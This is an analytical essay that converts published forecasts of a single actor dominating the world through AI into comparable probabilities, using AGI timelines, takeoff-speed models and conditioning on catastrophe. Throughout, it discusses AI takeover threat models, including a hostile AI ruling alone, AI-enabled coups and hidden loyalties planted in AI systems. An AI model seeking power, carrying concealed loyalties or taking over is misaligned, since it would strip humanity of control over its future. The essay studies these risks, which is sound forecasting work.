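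- Metaculus' weakly general system has a lower bar. In an older copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it must pass an easier conversation test and a test of common-sense language understanding, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

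Being good at the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge* would not enable a machine to dominate. Anyone who publishes a probability of dominance "given AGI" almost certainly means something stronger, so September 2027 is the wrong date to pair with it. Metaculus' general system is closer, though still weaker than the panel's AGI in most respects. One exception is the model car, its only physical test, since the panel's definition excludes physical work. Also, a credible statement from the developers is enough to settle the Metaculus question, whereas the panel's milestone requires more than half of a large group of experts to agree, and some of them may be slow to do so.

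Definitions can't explain the whole gap. The two Metaculus milestones differ considerably in difficulty, but Metaculus puts them only about three years apart. The panel's median, even assuming that AGI arrives, is nearly 20 years later than Metaculus' date for a general system. The panel and the Metaculus forecasters probably disagree about the speed of progress too. Metaculus' dates also change over time. The median for a general system was July 2032 when those 1,741 people had answered, well over a year later than its 2026 figure. The median in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027 when 1,674 people had answered, several months earlier than its 2026 figure.

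The table below shows how much the dates matter, using invented chances of dominance. For both sets of dates, the chance is first set at 30 per cent if AGI arrives, whenever that happens, and 1 per cent otherwise. The chance given AGI is then allowed to differ between early and late arrival. The Metaculus weights come from a lognormal curve through the median and upper quartile, with time measured from mid-2026.

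| Arrival dates | AGI by end of 2039 | AGI 2040 to 2100 | Dominance at 30% whenever AGI arrives | Dominance at 40% early, 20% late | Dominance at 20% early, 40% late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 20% | 60% | 24% | 20% | 28% |
| Metaculus, general system | 81% | 17% | 29% | 36% | 23% |

If the chance of dominance given AGI is fixed at 30 per cent, the totals for 2100 differ by only five points, although the two groups' median dates for AGI are about two decades apart. The difference is small because both forecasts put most of the probability of AGI's arrival before 2100. A 2050 deadline widens the gap. The panel's 40 per cent chance of AGI by then gives at most about 12 per cent for dominance, and Metaculus' chance of roughly 90 per cent gives at most about 27 per cent. These are maximums because dominance takes time, and an actor would have only a year if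 AGI arrived in 2049.

The order of the two forecasts can reverse when the chance of dominance depends on when AGI arrives. People who expect AGI soon should give dominance a higher probability than people who expect it later if early arrival favours one actor, and a lower probability if late arrival does. Two forecasters who disagree only about AGI's date could therefore still disagree about which of them should be more worried about dominance.

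Using 30 per cent for both definitions also slightly overstates the chance of dominance under Metaculus' definition. Suppose that only the panel's stronger kind of AGI makes dominance possible, and that it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, against 98 per cent for Metaculus' general system. A forecaster who gives dominance a 30 per cent chance after the stronger kind should then give it only about 24 per cent after the weaker kind (0.30 × 0.80 / 0.98), because the weaker kind could arrive without the stronger ever following.

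### Davidson's 10 per cent

Some estimates cover a period starting now and don't mention AGI. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), podcast host Gus Docker asked Davidson about the risk over the next 30 years of an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people use AI to seize power illegitimately. Davidson guessed "10% or something", and said he was thinking of the United States. He put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at around 2 per cent. When Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson said there was a risk but gave no number.

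A month later, Davidson gave AXRP the same 10 per cent for the United States without any time limit, and called it "very made up". He thought some steps were fairly likely, such as a handful of companies building superintelligent AI and their bosses wanting more power. He thought others were less likely than not, including an executive doing something flagrant and the attempt succeeding. Two steps at 40 per cent each give 16 per cent, which he considered roughly in the range of 10. He then noted that a coup could come from a company or from a president, and that perhaps he should add the two probabilities. With reasoning this loose, his estimate could easily have been 20 per cent.

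The 10 per cent is not conditional on AGI, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives. But it covers a different event, because a person could rule the United States without ruling the world. Davidson writes in *AI-enabled coups* that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads on AI. If, for illustration, half of successful American coups led to world domination, this route would contribute 5 per cent to the shared event. That would be a minimum for the narrow count over those 30 years, since a dominant actor might also emerge from another country or be an American government that had not been overthrown. Davidson thinks an uncaptured United States is unlikely to seize all the world's power, because it contains many groups committed to trade and democracy and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad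 cheaply.

### From a window to a yearly rate

The 30 years end in 2055 and the shared event can happen until 2100. The textbook way to bridge a difference like this is to assume the same risk every year. If the probability over T years is p, the yearly rate is

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T),

and the probability over any other number of years t is 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T). For Davidson's 10 per cent over 30 years, h is about 0.35 per cent a year. That makes about 1.7 per cent over five years and 23 per cent over the 75 years to 2100. Dividing and multiplying gives similar answers for small probabilities and absurd ones for large: a 60 per cent risk over ten years would become 120 per cent over twenty.

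A constant rate suits ordinary coups fairly well. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the world saw more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, or about four a year, mostly outside mature democracies. His 2 per cent estimate for the United States without AI converts to about 0.07 per cent a year, and it gives no reason to think one decade is much more dangerous than another.

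The AI part of Davidson's estimate is different because he expects the danger to emerge and be settled within about four years, possibly without an election in between. He also thinks that a society that programs its AI systems to preserve the balance of power could end up safer than today's democracies. If AGI arrived in 2030 and four years passed without a coup, a constant rate would still leave a 7 per cent risk over the rest of the 30 years, whereas on Davidson's view most of the danger would be over.

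His answer about the next five years also fits this, because he said he wouldn't think there was any risk on that timescale if AI could not automate AI research. In his scenario, AI research is automated in three years, a few people control superintelligent AI in four, and a takeover follows a year later. His five-year risk therefore mostly reflects the chance that AGI comes very soon, which a yearly rate of 0.35 per cent cannot capture.

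A better model ties the risk to AGI's arrival. Let r be the chance of a coup in the four years after AGI, and ignore other coups for simplicity. A coup before mid-2055 then needs AGI by about 2051, so

0.10 = r × P(AGI by 2051).

On the Forecasting Research Institute panel's dates, AGI has about a 41 per cent chance of arriving by then, so r is about 24 per cent. On Metaculus' dates, the chance is about 91 per cent and r is about 11 per cent. A published 10 per cent can therefore imply a conditional estimate more than twice as high, depending on when the forecaster expects AGI. Davidson's expectations are closer to Metaculus' dates, since he said there was a good chance that AI would match the best human researchers within a few years.

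Extending the window to 2100 gives about 19 per cent with the panel's dates and 11 per cent with Metaculus', compared with 23 per cent at a constant rate. With early AGI dates, the extra 45 years add almost nothing, because nearly all the futures that ever have AGI will have passed through the dangerous period by 2055.

The risk is probably spread over more than four years. Davidson thinks that AI surveillance and censorship could speed up a slide into autocracy without very powerful AI, and that today's systems could already do much of this work. A company boss could also plant hidden loyalties in AI systems during the dangerous years and use them much later, once armies depended on those systems. Some of the risk therefore falls before AGI and some long after, and a careful conversion would give each period its own term.

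## Estimates that assume a fast takeoff

Some forecasters tie dominance to how quickly AI improves rather than when it arrives. If machines go from human level to far beyond it in a few months, they argue, whoever leads at the start will end up too far ahead to catch. Priya, another hypothetical forecaster, gives a fast takeoff a 25 per cent chance, and the shared event an 80 per cent chance if takeoff is fast. She hasn't said how likely the event is if takeoff is slow.

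Priya has supplied two of the three numbers that the law of total probability needs. The third, the chance of dominance after a slow takeoff, lies somewhere between 0 and 1. With F for a fast takeoff, putting in each extreme gives the two ends of the range:

P(U | F)P(F) ≤ P(U) ≤ P(U | F)P(F) + 1 − P(F).

For Priya the range runs from 20 to 95 per cent.

If Priya gives dominance a 10 per cent chance after a slow takeoff, her total is 27.5 per cent (0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10). If she gives it 40 per cent, her total is 50 per cent. Two people could therefore publish identical views about fast takeoffs and still differ by almost a factor of two overall. Changing the unstated slow-takeoff estimate by ten points moves the total by 7.5 points, while changing the 80 per cent headline estimate by ten points moves it by only 2.5, because slow takeoffs are three times as likely as fast ones.

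Speed plausibly helps the leader. If it does, dominance is no more likely after a slow takeoff than after a fast one. Priya's total then cannot exceed 80 per cent, which still leaves a range of 60 points.

Her 25 per cent is probably also conditional on AGI arriving, since takeoff speed is only defined if a takeoff happens. In that case, the 27.5 per cent is conditional on AGI too and has to be converted as in the previous section. Multiplying it by the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 80 per cent chance of AGI this century gives about 22 per cent.

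### Several tests of "fast"

Bostrom measured takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, objects that both endpoints are hard to define, and prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She then defines the speed of takeoff as how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields make in each calendar year.

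In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

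In his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson thinks the bigger disagreements concern the climb to human-level AI, which Bostrom's interval leaves out.

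The same future can be fast by one of these tests and slow by another. Suppose AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in January 2028 and all of them in January 2031, and superintelligence follows in May 2031. Factories take longer to build than software, so world output doubles between 2030 and 2034 and first doubles within a single year in 2036. The takeoff is fast by Bostrom's test, since his interval lasts four months, but slow by Christiano's. Davidson's interval is three years.

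Davidson's own expectations are similar. His median estimate for the time AI takes to go from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks is three years, but his best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence is less than a year, because he thinks AI workers would by then have multiplied the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

This is why a probability that takeoff is fast cannot be multiplied by a conditional probability that uses a different definition of "fast". Suppose Priya counts a takeoff as fast if Davidson's interval lasts under a year, and a reader takes P(F) from someone who gives a 60 per cent chance that AGI leads to superintelligence within a year. Multiplying this by Priya's conditional probability of 0.80 gives 48 per cent, whereas her own figures give 20 per cent.

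Converting properly takes one more belief. Suppose Priya accepts the 60 per cent, and thinks that every takeoff that is fast by her test is fast by the reader's too. Then in 35 per cent of futures AI takes years to climb from a fifth of all tasks to the whole and leaps ahead only at the end. Rivals would have had years of warning in those futures, so she might give dominance 30 per cent there. Her conditional for the reader's test is

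(0.25 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.30) / 0.60 ≈ 0.51,

so about 51 per cent, not 80. Multiplying that by 0.60 gives 30.5 per cent, the correct contribution from both groups of futures. Without Priya's view of the middle group, nobody can do this conversion, and forecasters almost never publish such a view.

### How likely a fast takeoff is

Davidson's report gives the fullest distribution. His best guess was that automating all tasks takes about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (training computation multiplied by software efficiency) as automating a fifth of them, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible to him. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, developers would cross that gap in about eight years, or about five if AI speeds up AI research. When Davidson varied all his inputs in a simulation, the median was about three years.

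The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a later stage of AI development. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer. Its last is a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. In between, AI must acquire "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, ran it with his own settings and then adjusted the results by judgement.

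| Forecast | Interval | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, Davidson's simulation | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | about 15% | about 50% |
| Open Philanthropy, Davidson's judgement | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | about 25% | 50% |
| Open Philanthropy, Davidson's judgement | 20% to 100% of tasks in AI software and hardware research | 10% | about 30% |
| AI Futures Project, simulation | Automated coder to superintelligence | 26% | 43% |
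| AI Futures Project, Lifland's judgement | Automated coder to superintelligence | 30% | 60% |

(The figures marked "about" are readings between Davidson's published percentiles.)

Davidson's 25 per cent and Lifland's 30 per cent cover different periods, with Lifland's starting and ending later. Davidson also assumed that full automation arrives by 2100, while Lifland's figures apply only if someone builds an automated coder. The second and third rows both come from Davidson's report, but the chance of a takeoff in under a year drops from 25 to 10 per cent between them. Davidson expects AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy, so AI can do a fifth of AI research before it can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, and the period measured for research starts earlier.

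The 2023 figures are now mostly of historical interest. They followed from a belief that AGI would be very hard to train. In Davidson's report, takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to train, because developers have a smaller gap to cross. Had he assumed that training AGI would take a hundred-thousandth of the computation, he would have put about a 40 per cent chance on a takeoff of under a year. The AI Futures Project says that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating his model with newer data moves its date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His 25 per cent estimate would presumably be higher today.

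Another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, needs a similar correction. It estimates how far AI could improve through better software alone. Replying to comments, one of the authors agreed that the paper's range for the ultimate limits of software was too narrow, and that it would be fair to put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

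The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), responds to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR put progress at the AI company Anthropic at about twice its historical pace, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

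They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with AI systems possibly taking over within 6 to 12 months. Whether that would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's 2018 test depends on how world output changes, perhaps after the takeover.

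These are forecasts of dates, so they belong with the arrival probabilities in the previous section and cannot be used as estimates of P(F). They do suggest short intervals between milestones. If the superhuman researcher arrives some time in 2027 and AI that can do all office work has roughly even odds of arriving by the end of that year, the two must often arrive within months of each other.

Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so we need to remove that condition to get an unconditional estimate. A slowdown is a real possibility, since they call for a pause themselves. Suppose the chance of AI that does all white-collar work before 2028 is 50 per cent without a slowdown and 10 per cent with one, and a slowdown has a 30 per cent chance of happening. The unconditional chance is then 38 per cent (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10).

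### A curve in place of the split

It is better to estimate the probability of dominance for each length of takeoff than to divide takeoffs into fast and slow. That division suggests that the probability changes abruptly at the dividing line, but it would be odd if dominance were 80 per cent likely after a takeoff of eleven months and 10 per cent likely after one of thirteen.

Here is a toy model that does this. The leader dominates if its lead over the nearest rival is more than half the length of the takeoff, so that it is past the midpoint before the rival begins. Nobody knows how long the lead will be. The model treats it as exponentially distributed with a mean of six months, which makes short leads common and long ones rare: half are under about four months, and about one in seven is over a year. For a takeoff lasting T months and a mean lead of m months,

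P(U | T) = e^(−T/2m).

With m = 6, dominance has a 78 per cent chance after a three-month takeoff, 37 per cent after a twelve-month one and 5 per cent after a three-year one. If those three lengths have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the total is

0.2 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29.

A person with exactly these beliefs could publish different headline estimates depending on how they define "fast". If it means three months or less, the chance of dominance given a fast takeoff is 78 per cent. If it means a year or less, the chance is 53 per cent. The overall chance of dominance is 29 per cent under either definition, because the probability of a fast takeoff and the chance of dominance given a slow one also change with the definition.

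The estimate has to be weighted across takeoff lengths because very short takeoffs add far more to the chance of dominance than very long ones take away. Putting the average length, about 22 months, straight into the formula gives only 16 per cent, which is too low.

The same curve can be applied to published distributions instead of invented weights. Davidson's percentiles for the whole economy, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between them, give a total of about 22 per cent. His percentiles for AI research tasks give about 11 per cent. Both totals use the same report and the same assumed lead, but the second is half the first because it measures takeoff from a different starting point. Anyone who assumes that the lead must exceed half the takeoff therefore has to specify which takeoff they mean.

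Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it lasts less than three. These figures put the total probability that one actor dominates between 13 per cent, if every takeoff is as long as its band allows, and 43 per cent, if every takeoff is as short as possible. Most of that uncertainty comes from takeoffs shorter than a year, since a rival six months behind would have far less time to catch up in a two-week takeoff than in an eleven-month one.

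The next table keeps the weights at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and changes the lead.

| Mean lead | 3-month takeoff | 12-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 37% | 5% | 29% |
| 3 months | 61% | 14% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 12 months | 88% | 61% | 22% | 47% |
| 3, 6 and 12 months as takeoff lengthens | 61% | 37% | 22% | 34% |
| 12, 6 and 3 months as takeoff lengthens | 88% | 37% | 0.2% | 29% |

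Halving the lead cuts the total by nearly half, from 29 to 16 per cent, but takes only 17 points off the figure for the shortest takeoff. Publishing only the fast-takeoff figure therefore hides most of the effect of a disagreement about leads. Forecasters do disagree about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in December 2025 that he did not expect any company to have as large a lead as the fictional one in the group's scenario *AI 2027*.

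In the last two rows, the lead depends on takeoff speed. Leads might be short in fast takeoffs because these happen when AGI turns out to be easy, so several developers are close to it. They might be long because a fast takeoff begins with a breakthrough that one developer keeps secret. A forecaster with the first view would publish a lower estimate for a three-month takeoff than one with the second (61 per cent against 88) but have a higher unconditional probability (34 per cent against 29).

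The requirement that the lead be half the takeoff is also a guess. Only the ratio between the lead and the required share affects the result, so requiring a lead as long as the entire takeoff has the same effect as halving the lead, and gives 16 per cent again. Two forecasters could therefore think they disagree about how far ahead American companies are when they actually disagree about how far ahead a winner needs to be.

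Takeoff speed may also be related to when AGI arrives. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the earlier AI automates coding, the faster the takeoff tends to be. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He suggests that if AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first methods that work will probably use it inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for sudden improvement.

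This dispute may matter less than it seems for a total to 2100. Suppose a quarter of takeoffs last three months and the rest last 36. Suppose also that AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and that the mean lead is six months if it comes early and three months if it comes late. If takeoff speed is unrelated to the date of AGI, the toy model gives 19 per cent. If 40 per cent of early takeoffs and 10 per cent of late ones are short, it gives 20 per cent.

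### Why speed should help the leader, and what limits it

The argument linking speed to dominance starts with the fact that power depends on the gap in technology, and a lead of a given length produces a larger gap when progress is faster. If research runs s times faster than it used to, a lead of L calendar years equals L × s years of progress at the old pace. With a six-month lead, a tenfold speed-up gives a gap of five years, and a two-hundredfold speed-up gives a gap of a century.

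On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that differing views on takeoff speed underlie many disagreements about AI. People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI that automates its own research will become vastly superhuman within months, and will then need months, weeks or even days to invent technologies that would have taken humans centuries. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, she thinks the first country to build AGI would probably be able to impose its will on the others. People who expect a slow takeoff think the feedback loop needs robots, factories and chip plants as well as software, so the world will take years to become unrecognisable. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, in which case a six-month lead would not grow.

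One weak point in the argument is that it treats the lead as fixed while everything else accelerates. Even if the lead did stay fixed, it is unclear whether a gap of any size would be enough against states with nuclear weapons.

A lead lasts only until rivals copy what the leader has done, and copying could speed up too. Suppose a year of progress after AGI is worth a hundred years of progress today. If only research has accelerated, a one-year lead is like a hundred-year lead now, and whoever has it could probably dominate. But if the whole of society has accelerated a hundredfold, including espionage, engineers' moves between companies, reverse engineering and government responses, gaining a one-year lead would be as hard as gaining a hundred-year lead is today. No state or company now has a lead close to that, and a single winner would be no more likely than it is today.

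If research speeds up by a factor s and copying by a factor d, a lead that would be L years today equals L × s/d years of progress at the old pace. With research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead equals fifty years of such progress if copying has not sped up, five years if copying is ten times faster, and six months if copying is also a hundred times faster.

Copying depends partly on people and institutions, for example in courts, hiring and construction, which AI may speed up less than it speeds up research. So a faster takeoff probably favours a single winner, but nobody has measured by how much.

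The toy model's result depends heavily on how much leads shrink in faster takeoffs. The model gave every takeoff a mean lead of six months, which assumes that copying does not speed up at all. Suppose instead that six months is right only for a three-year takeoff. If leads shrink in proportion to the length of the takeoff, the chance of dominance is 5 per cent at every speed, so a faster takeoff no longer makes dominance more likely. If leads shrink only with the square root of the speed-up, the chances are 42, 18 and 5 per cent from the fastest takeoff to the slowest, and the total is 16 per cent, a little over half the original 29.

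Evidence about copying is already mixed. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model. Such a theft could erase a lead of any length overnight, though the thief would still need enough chips to use what it had stolen. But METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research inside at least one company. If AI makes a leader's research 1.7 times as fast while its rivals keep the old pace, the leader gains an extra 0.7 years of old-pace progress every year. However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has been reporting a fast internal pace too. If rivals get the same help from AI, the leader doesn't pull further ahead in this way.

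The cause of a takeoff may matter as much as its speed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that an explosion driven by software alone would by default concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also needs better chips and many more chip factories would be spread across many countries and industries. This second kind would start more gradually, but they think it could still become very fast.

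A high conditional probability of dominance does not fit every fast takeoff. Lifland's simulation gave a 43 per cent chance of a takeoff under three years, and he raised it to 60 partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect these effects to spread power more widely. If those effects account for most of the extra 17 points, the chance of dominance should be lower for those points than for the first 43. With a 50 per cent chance for the first 43 points and 20 per cent for the extra 17, the conditional probability for takeoffs under three years is about 42 per cent. Applying 50 per cent to all 60 points would overstate their contribution to the total probability of dominance by about five points.

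### One actor after a slow takeoff

The lower bound at the start of this section is correct only if a slow takeoff never ends with one actor in charge. Kokotajlo argued against that assumption in 2019, before *AI 2027*. He reasoned that a slow takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. If technology advances ten times as quickly as it does now, a two-year lead over everyone else is equivalent to a twenty-year lead today, and armies twenty years behind their opponents have often lost badly. Kokotajlo acknowledged in a follow-up that the objection about copying applies here too.

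How much of a lead a winner needs is also uncertain. In economic terms, an actor that wants to overpower everyone else needs a large share of something that decides conflicts, such as world output or AI chips, and a slow takeoff gives others time to keep their shares. But a slow takeoff also leaves time for politics, alliances and war, which Adolf Hitler used to go from controlling almost none of the world's resources in 1920 to ruling much of Europe by 1940. He lost because the countries he had not conquered combined against him, so his example supports a high chance of someone coming close better than a high chance of someone succeeding.

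Anthis expects a slow takeoff but still gave a single superintelligence a 75 per cent chance. In the toy model, with a mean lead of twelve months, one actor has a 22 per cent chance of dominating after a three-year takeoff. Half of the model's takeoffs last that long, so they contribute 11 percentage points to the 47 per cent total chance of dominance.

Kokotajlo's more recent doubts that companies will have large leads make this route seem less likely for a company, though not necessarily for a country. Several American developers could be within weeks of one another and years ahead of everyone else. For one actor to use that lead, the United States government would have to put those companies under a single command, and a slow takeoff would give it more time to do so.

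## Estimates that assume no catastrophe

Some forecasters set aside the futures in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control, and estimate who dominates in the rest. Excluding these catastrophes raises the probability of each remaining outcome. Suppose Omar, another hypothetical forecaster, imagines 100 futures. One government or company dominates in 30 of them, several powers balance one another in 50, and a catastrophe happens in 20. Omar's unconditional estimate that one actor will dominate is 30 per cent, but his estimate given no catastrophe is 37.5 per cent (30 of the remaining 80 futures).

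To reverse the step, write C for catastrophe:

P(U) = P(U | no C)(1 − P(C)) + P(U | C)P(C).

The first half equals Omar's original 30 per cent (0.375 × 0.80). The second half covers futures in which a catastrophe happens and one actor also dominates. Omar expects a catastrophe in 20 of every 100 futures. If a single AI rules the world in 12 of those 20, his total is 42 per cent.

The formula has the same form as the one for a fast takeoff, but here the missing number depends partly on what counts as one actor dominating. Two people can picture the same world under a hostile AI and disagree about whether a single actor dominates it or the question no longer applies.

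### One forecast, four numbers

Nikola Jurkovic's LessWrong forecast, *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, gives a 17 per cent chance of one nation dominating. He posted it after the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He expects the world to settle into one of three stable states: one nation in control, no nation with a decisive advantage until at least the end of the century, or an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. He puts the chance of the world reaching one of these states by the end of 2031 at about 50 per cent.

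Jurkovic estimates the three outcomes indirectly. He starts with what the leading AI project will attempt, then estimates how often each attempt avoids catastrophe.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Attempted, no catastrophe | Attempted, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

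We can picture the estimates as twelve equally likely futures. In eight, the leading project tries to dominate, and two of those end with one nation in control and six in catastrophe. In the other four, the project aims for a balance of power, and three end in a balance and one in catastrophe. Overall, one nation gains control in two futures (17 per cent), a balance of power results in three (25 per cent), and seven end in catastrophe (58 per cent).

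Anyone summarising these beliefs could choose among four numbers:

- **17 per cent**, the chance that one nation dominates and humanity keeps control (2 of 12).
- **40 per cent**, the chance that one nation dominates given no catastrophe (2 of 5).
- **67 per cent**, the chance that the leading project tries to dominate (8 of 12).
- **75 per cent**, the chance that one actor of any kind dominates, if every catastrophe is a takeover by a single AI (9 of 12).

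The 67 per cent can also be a forecast of outcomes. If one AI ends up in charge after each of the six failed bids, but not after the catastrophe on the cooperative path, one actor dominates in eight of the twelve futures. Every bid would then produce a dominant actor, but usually that would be an AI rather than the actor that made the bid.

The 17 per cent may be too high even by Jurkovic's own account, because he treats every bid that avoids catastrophe as a success. In one of his scenarios, a state's secret project is discovered, the other nuclear powers demand real concessions, and the state joins a multinational project instead. In another, a state in the same position buys time with token concessions and wins anyway. He thinks a few months' delay might be enough, and notes that two years passed between a defector revealing the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme and inspections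 by foreign governments.

Rivals could also use force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance. If one of the two surviving bids in the twelve futures ended in a balance of power, the 17 per cent would fall to 8 and the 40 per cent to 20. The 67 per cent would stay the same, since the project would still have tried to dominate.

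### Whether a ruling AI counts

In a footnote to *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, Jurkovic allows that superintelligent AI could create a unipolar or a multipolar world after humanity has lost, but he counts both as catastrophes. This suits his comparison of goals that a government might pursue, because a government that sets out to rule the world and loses control of its AI has failed. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also separates one superpower's permanent dominance from the loss of control to AI. Keeping the categories separate lets their probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

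Matolcsi (2026), in *Pause at least after unipolarity*, includes AI takeover in his forecast. He expects a worldwide monopoly on violence to emerge, probably within our lifetime, and the actor that establishes it could be a misaligned AI, a victorious country or a peaceful coalition. He expects this mainly because the alternative seems implausible to him. Hostile great powers would have to keep pointing weapons at one another forever, with ever better AI, and never gain or use a big enough advantage to disarm the others. A takeover by one AI would end that rivalry as surely as a conquest by one country, so leaving it out would make his claim look less likely for a reason unrelated to his argument. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further, since their "unipolar outcome" requires an AI that seeks power for itself.

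Both classifications are reasonable because they answer different questions. How many actors hold decisive power is one matter, and whether people still control their future is another. A world ruled by one hostile AI is unipolar and a catastrophe. Jurkovic's twelve futures can be sorted both ways at once, with x for the number of catastrophes in which a single AI ends up dominating:

| | One actor dominates | No single actor dominates |
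|---|---|---|
| Humanity keeps control | 2 | 3 |
| Catastrophe | x | 7 − x |

The narrow count includes only the two futures at the top left, which total 17 per cent. The wide count adds x, so it could be anywhere from 17 to 75 per cent.

Jurkovic gives a hint about x in his reply to a commenter who thought the post assumed that a nation would gain a decisive advantage before AI became dangerous. He answered that the outcome he thought most likely, at about 58 per cent, was that "the AI takes over" while nations compete or fail to coordinate. That sounds like one AI, which would put the wide count near 75 per cent, but the phrase is casual and may not be meant to specify how many AIs take over. In later remarks, he gives more than a 50 per cent chance that companies will race ahead and start a loop of AI improving AI within three years. He thinks several companies will then probably have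 similarly capable systems. If several AIs are evenly matched, it is less obvious that one would end up ruling the others.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. In one scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination. Of the 135 researchers invited, 75 replied, and the survey found all the scenarios roughly equally likely. That gives the single AI about a fifth of the probability, or a little less. With a fifth in place of x/7, Jurkovic's wide count is about 28 per cent.

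A fifth is probably too low, because a single AI that took over slowly would not fit the scenario's description. It may also not be anyone's view, since researchers strongly favoured particular scenarios but disagreed about which. One might think nearly all AI catastrophes involve a lone superintelligence, and another might think almost none do.

Some catastrophes would clearly have no ruler. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until civilisation cannot recover. The accumulative path could end with no one in charge, and a catastrophe of that kind belongs in neither the narrow nor the wide count.

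Some futures in the catastrophe row can also belong in the narrow count, because the shared event sorts futures by the first actor to dominate. If a state conquers the world and later loses it to its own AI, Jurkovic would call that a catastrophe, but it belongs in the narrow count. He does not claim that a human faction is likely to get a decisive advantage before AI takes over, so the addition to his narrow count should be small. If one of his seven catastrophes were of this kind, the count would rise from 17 to 25 per cent.

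### When assuming survival changes the estimate

Conditioning on survival can make an unlikely outcome look fairly likely. Around 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, the world would see a global war, a collapse in population or a world government by 2000. Matolcsi guesses that Russell gave these three outcomes a combined probability of about 90 per cent. Suppose he gave 80 per cent to war or collapse and 10 per cent to world government. His probability of world government given no war or collapse would then have been 50 per cent (10 out of 20), five times the unconditional figure.

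For AI, the effect depends on whether bidding for dominance is more dangerous than cooperating. It is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let a be the chance that the leading project tries to dominate, s the chance that a bid avoids catastrophe, and t the chance that cooperation does. If every attempt that avoids catastrophe achieves its aim, then

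odds of U given no C = a/(1 − a) × s/t.

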